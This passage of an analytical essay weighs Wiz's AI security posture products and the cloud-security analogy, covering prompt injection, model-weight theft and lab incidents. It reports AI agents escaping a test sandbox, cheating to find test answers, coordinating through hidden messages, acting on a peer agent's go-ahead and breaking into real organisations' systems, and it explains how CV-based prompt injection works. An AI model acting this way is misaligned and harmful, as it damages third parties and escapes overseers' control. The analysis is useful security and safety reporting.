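In its 2023 press release, Wiz called itself the "first ever CNAPP" to include AI-SPM. Wiz's claim is narrow, because it would still be true if a company without a CNAPP had offered the same checks earlier.

Later rivals differ from Wiz mostly in what they cover. By November 2025, Palo Alto Networks had an AI-SPM dashboard that showed bad settings and live threats together. Its *Onboard ChatGPT Enterprise* explains how to connect the dashboard to the version of ChatGPT that companies buy for staff, whereas Wiz's 2024 connection was to OpenAI's developer platform. A Bitdefender product covers the computers that Wiz's original scan left out. It lists the AI assistants and MCP servers on Windows machines and scores their settings, according to The Hacker News' *Product Walkthrough* (2026). Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* describes a start-up,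 Geordie AI, that looks for agents in code, in the cloud and on employees' devices. The documentation for all these products is later than Wiz's launch, which fits Wiz's claim to have been first but does not prove it, because the dates are not those of the products' first releases.

### Evidence that it reduces incidents

The evidence for the product comes mostly from Wiz and its customers. Wiz's homepage, *AI Cybersecurity for All Your Cloud and AI Applications*, displays awards from the review site G2 for qualities such as ease of use, and cites 916 reviews. It also quotes satisfied customers, including Vend's head of product security, who says the Red Agent caught serious flaws that traditional testing and Vend's bug bounty program had missed.

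A Wiz agent also found a critical flaw in the automated tasks that Snowflake, a data company, runs on GitHub. GitHub's own security scan had missed it, a Wiz researcher told Poireault (2026) in *Wiz AI Agent Finds Critical Snowflake GitHub Repo Flaw*. Successes like these are good evidence that the agents can find real flaws, but they don't show how many flaws the agents miss or how many false alarms they raise. Wiz also says some teams have cut their repair times from hours to minutes, but it doesn't name the teams or say how many there are.

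Wiz's product posts do not cite an independent test of whether companies with AI-SPM suffer fewer incidents, though someone may have run one. Such a test would be hard to design because a company that starts monitoring its AI will discover incidents it used to miss, so its count could rise even as it becomes safer. A better test might have outside testers attack similar companies with and without the product and compare how far they get.

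*The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Token Security, which sells protection for AI agents. In the survey, 68% of organisations said they had high visibility into their agents, but 65% had suffered a security incident involving an agent in the past year. If both figures cover the same organisations, at least 33% had an incident despite reporting high visibility. They may have overestimated their visibility, or they may have seen the agent clearly but not fixed the problem in time.

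## Where the comparison with the cloud holds and where it fails

Rappaport's comparison with the cloud holds best for ordinary businesses. Many rent AI from a cloud provider or run it on rented machines alongside their other software, so they can repeat the mistakes they made with storage folders and databases.

### Old mistakes in new software

Wiz's own researchers keep finding such mistakes. Amitai Cohen, responsible for threat research at the company, told Techzine that many of the weaknesses his team found in AI systems were "the same old identity things, network things". He gave the example of tools such as Langflow, which people use to build AI applications. The makers warn users in the documentation not to put these tools on the internet, but users do it anyway. Some of these users are data scientists or human-resources staff with no background in software development.

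Cohen also said that 80% of the configurations Wiz checked were still the supplier's defaults. Cloud providers have often kept unsafe defaults because older customers' software depends on them. Perhaps the most useful lesson from the cloud is that if AI suppliers choose safe defaults early, most customers will be protected without doing anything.

In *AI models expose new attack surfaces through misconfiguration* (Caruana, 2026), Arie Zilberstein, Wiz's vice-president of threat detection and response, says attackers target companies' AI models because "often, they're not configured properly". Zilberstein worried most about a model that outsiders can reach and that can read internal data, which is an ordinary kind of attack path.

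### Prompt injection

An open storage folder has a correct setting, and once somebody chooses it the problem is over. Prompt injection has no such setting.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C. It compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. If a website pastes a visitor's text straight into one of these commands, the visitor can type something that looks like a command and get the database to run it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

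A language model receives the developer's instructions and outside text as one sequence of tokens (pieces of words), with no separate channel for commands, and predicts what comes next. If a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, a candidate can hide a line in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may do so. Developers can make this attack, called prompt injection, harder by labeling the CV as data or training the model to prioritize the developer's instructions. Blocking known phrases works poorly because attackers can reword them. David C concluded that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and advised buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop it.

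Attackers have also used the same property in malware. Cohen described S1ngularity, malicious code in shared software packages that misused the AI tools on developers' laptops. Analysts usually study malware's code to learn what it will do. When the malicious part is a request in plain English, the AI tool works out the details at run time, so defenders have to detect the attack while it is happening.

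The best defense of the cloud comparison is that a company can limit the damage even if it cannot prevent the trick. David C recommended ordinary software controls on what a model can do, since no wording in a CV can override them. He also passed on a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing somebody's text should have only that person's privileges. A job applicant cannot open the payroll database, so the screening tool should not be able to open it while processing the applicant's CV, which limits the worst result to a bad interview list.

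Those privileges are settings, and Wiz's inventory of each agent's tools and data is a sensible way to check them. This part of the cloud's remedy therefore also applies to agents, but it is difficult to use because companies buy agents largely to combine kinds of access. For example, an assistant cannot arrange a meeting with a stranger unless it can see its owner's calendar while reading the stranger's email.

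David C's history of the database attack also resembles Rappaport's story of the cloud. Developers built websites on SQL before they had learned to secure it, attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches led to better defaults. He feared a similar wave of breaches from AI applications. His account is less hopeful than Wiz's because nobody yet knows a default that would keep instructions and data apart.

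### Agents that exceed their authority

Prompt injection requires an attacker. In July 2026, however, AI agents at OpenAI left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, with no attacker involved.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could attack software, and had turned off some of its usual safeguards to do so. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. The agents found previously unknown flaws in it, used it to get online and left one another messages there. Then they searched other companies' systems for the test answers. They got into Hugging Face partly with login credentials that its users had exposed on the public internet.

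Better configuration would have prevented a good part of this. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, Horatau (2026), a security engineer, calls it a classic failure of isolation. He points out that designers of test environments have long assumed that an intruder will eventually get out, and have added further barriers for that case. OpenAI also had software that monitored agents' written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. The company believes the software's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

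Some of the failure came from how people handled warnings. One OpenAI team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with an outage of the same service in July did not know how significant those findings were. Microsoft had also received a warning about its leaking link and dismissed it.

Configuration does not explain why the agents set out to break in. OpenAI attributes this to training that had rewarded some cheating and to the agents rarely giving up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. One agent had doubts about running unauthorised code at Hugging Face until another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, which the first took as permission. This is close to prompt injection,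 except that the instruction came from a fellow agent rather than an attacker. Other agents read the same messages and refused to take part, though they had the same access.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The incidents began with a misconfiguration that left a test environment run by a partner, Irregular, connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models it was not (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) likewise attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the companies. The models got in with basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. Sealing the environment would have prevented all three incidents.

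The models still behaved differently once they had reason to think their targets were real. The oldest, Opus 4.7, continued its attack. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic warned against reading much into three uncontrolled cases, but they suggest that a bad setting determines what a model can reach but not what it will do there.

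Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it gave more weight to the models' part, blaming both its operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. By then the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so they already knew about the connection that a posture check could have reported.

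Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify that the environment is sealed before each test and to monitor the test as it runs. It also now asks them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). Unlike a sealed network, a written instruction works only if the model follows it.

### Protecting model weights

Unlike most businesses, frontier AI labs also have model weights to protect. Weights are the numbers set during training, and a thief who copies them has a copy of the model.

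In a report based partly on interviews with 32 experts, the American research organisation RAND (2024) explained why the theft of model weights matters. Training GPT-4 had reportedly cost $78 million, while running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief pays only the running cost and can use the model without its maker's restrictions or monitoring. According to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report covers 38 ways of stealing weights and attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. The report proposes five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each with a preliminary list of measures.

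Posture management can partly protect model weights from theft. Weights are large files, terabytes in the biggest models, and most people who use a model never need to copy them. A scan can show which accounts can read the files and whether the machines holding them can send data out. But a spy on the lab's staff may need access to the weights for their job, so a scan of the settings would find nothing wrong. A state may also know of a software flaw that nobody else has found.

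Misconfigurations still matter at this level, and specialists can miss them. Irregular, whose chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report, ran the test environment, and neither it nor Anthropic knew that the environment was open to the internet.

The know-how behind a model is harder to protect than the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended RAND's approach to the methods labs use to improve their models. An engineer can give away such a method in a short conversation, and an intruder can learn it by glimpsing a screen. The researchers therefore recommend dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it. Protection against the most capable states could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel, for which the history of cloud security offers little guidance. Some of these measures would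 take years and government help.

The labs' current commitments mix familiar cloud security with newer measures. By the end of August 2026, Anthropic had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and had retired old configurations and shared services. Its computing clusters also blocked all outgoing traffic by default by then. OpenAI promised tighter control of access to weights and better-isolated test environments. It also began requiring monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and testing that involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. Neither company said in these announcements which of RAND's levels it meets.

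Anthropic's reasons for its changes are good evidence for Rappaport's point about pace. The company said it had decided in April that its exposure was "growing faster than our defenses". It had been creating training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) faster than it could check them. When it stopped to look, it found problems in over 10% of those in use, including broken tasks, opportunities to cheat and misconfigurations. Wiz describes the same pattern of hurried adoption, and here it occurred inside one of the companies that make the technology. But a scanner for cloud settings would not detect that a task rewards cheating.

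### What Rappaport has said about the labs

In March 2026, when Google completed its purchase of Wiz, Rappaport wrote that Wiz worked with "most of the Frontier AI labs". Nearly six months later, he called it an honour for Wiz to have the trust of "top AI frontier labs". He did not name the labs or describe what Wiz protects for them. A lab might use Wiz on the systems that hold its model weights, or only on its website and customer accounts.

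Rappaport does not appear to have made a fuller public argument about the labs' security, so applying his comparison to them is largely an inference from Wiz's customers, research and products. The research is the best support, because DeepSeek's open database belonged to an AI developer and NVIDIAScape affected the kind of shared processors that companies use to run models. Neither case involved a known theft of weights.

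Wiz's ownership raises a further problem for labs. Customers have to let Wiz read their cloud accounts, and Wiz now belongs to Google, which has its own frontier lab. In *Google Cloud’s New CISO Chris Betz on Integrating AI in Cyber Defenses* (Poireault, 2026), Betz described his division as sitting "in the middle of a frontier AI lab". A rival lab that uses Wiz gives a competitor's subsidiary a detailed map of its systems. Google has promised that Wiz will keep serving customers on every cloud, but a rival might reasonably want assurances about who can see that map.

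### How much is new

People at Wiz differ in how far they think AI changes security. Luttwak, the chief technology officer, went furthest when he told Globes in June 2026 that "everything we have done to date in cybersecurity needs to change". He said AI models had become better than the best humans at work on software vulnerabilities. Companies used to have about a month to fix a critical flaw, he said, but attackers now learned to exploit one within hours. He wanted defenders to keep running the newest models against their own systems to find flaws before attackers do.

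Later evidence from his colleagues supports his point about speed. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, reported "explosive growth" in successful attacks by AI agents that November.

Luttwak's argument is compatible with Cohen's view that most of the weaknesses are old. If attackers' agents search the internet constantly, a forgotten database that might once have gone unnoticed for months could be found the same day. The company's mistake is the same, but it has far less time to correct it. The argument is therefore consistent with the idea that companies should know what they own.

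The phrase "new attack surface" obscures some of this difference. Cohen called S1ngularity's misuse of AI tools "a brand new attack surface", meaning a method that had not existed a year earlier. Zilberstein used nearly the same words for the familiar mistake of misconfiguration, now made with AI models. Godfrey (2026), in Google's *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, uses the idea more broadly still, describing AI as "a new surface area" that includes models, agents and data. Cloud security remedies suit the problem Zilberstein describes much better than the one Cohen describes.

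Luttwak also compared AI models directly with the cloud, calling both infrastructure. But he was answering a question about what American restrictions on AI models meant for Israel. His comparison concerned dependence on a foreign supplier, which is a different risk from a break-in.

### Wiz's and Google's commercial interests

Wiz finds these risks, publicises them and sells protection against them. Google, its owner, sells the cloud and AI services that customers need to protect. CRN's *Google-Wiz Innovation Plans* describes a joint security platform meant both to defend AI models and to use them for defence. The AI labs are Wiz's customers and also its competitors. In his six-month post, Rappaport boasted that Wiz's system for finding flaws in code had outscored Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak on one test.

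Rappaport also invests his own money in the field. He made ten investments in the first half of 2026, in areas including identity security and autonomous defence, according to CTech's *Assaf Rappaport*. One company he backed, called A, uses AI to break into its customers' systems and then helps to repair them. *Why Lightspeed and Wiz’s Assaf Rappaport bet $37 million* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that A found 1.2 million sensitive records that had been exposed for seven years at one customer, whose existing security tools had missed them.

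Even so, the individual cases are credible. Microsoft cancelled its link and NVIDIA repaired its software, which they would probably not have done if the problems weren't real. OpenAI and Anthropic published embarrassing accounts of their own failures, and Anthropic's admission that its defences had fallen behind supports Rappaport's argument from outside Wiz.

Wiz's commercial interest is a better reason to doubt its sense of proportion. Its researchers are good at finding exposed databases and its products detect them, so its publications will contain a lot of them. It has less occasion to study dishonest employees or models that learned to cheat in training. It also has a reason to call the attack surface new, since customers who think their existing tools are enough will not buy another.

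In March 2026, Rappaport said of Wiz's customers, "With Wiz, they don't have to choose between speed and security." This claim most deserves suspicion, because Anthropic and OpenAI both had to choose that year. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. At the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while the company tested its safeguards. Other businesses may face the same choice over a single agent. David C advises that a language model may not be suitable for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection.
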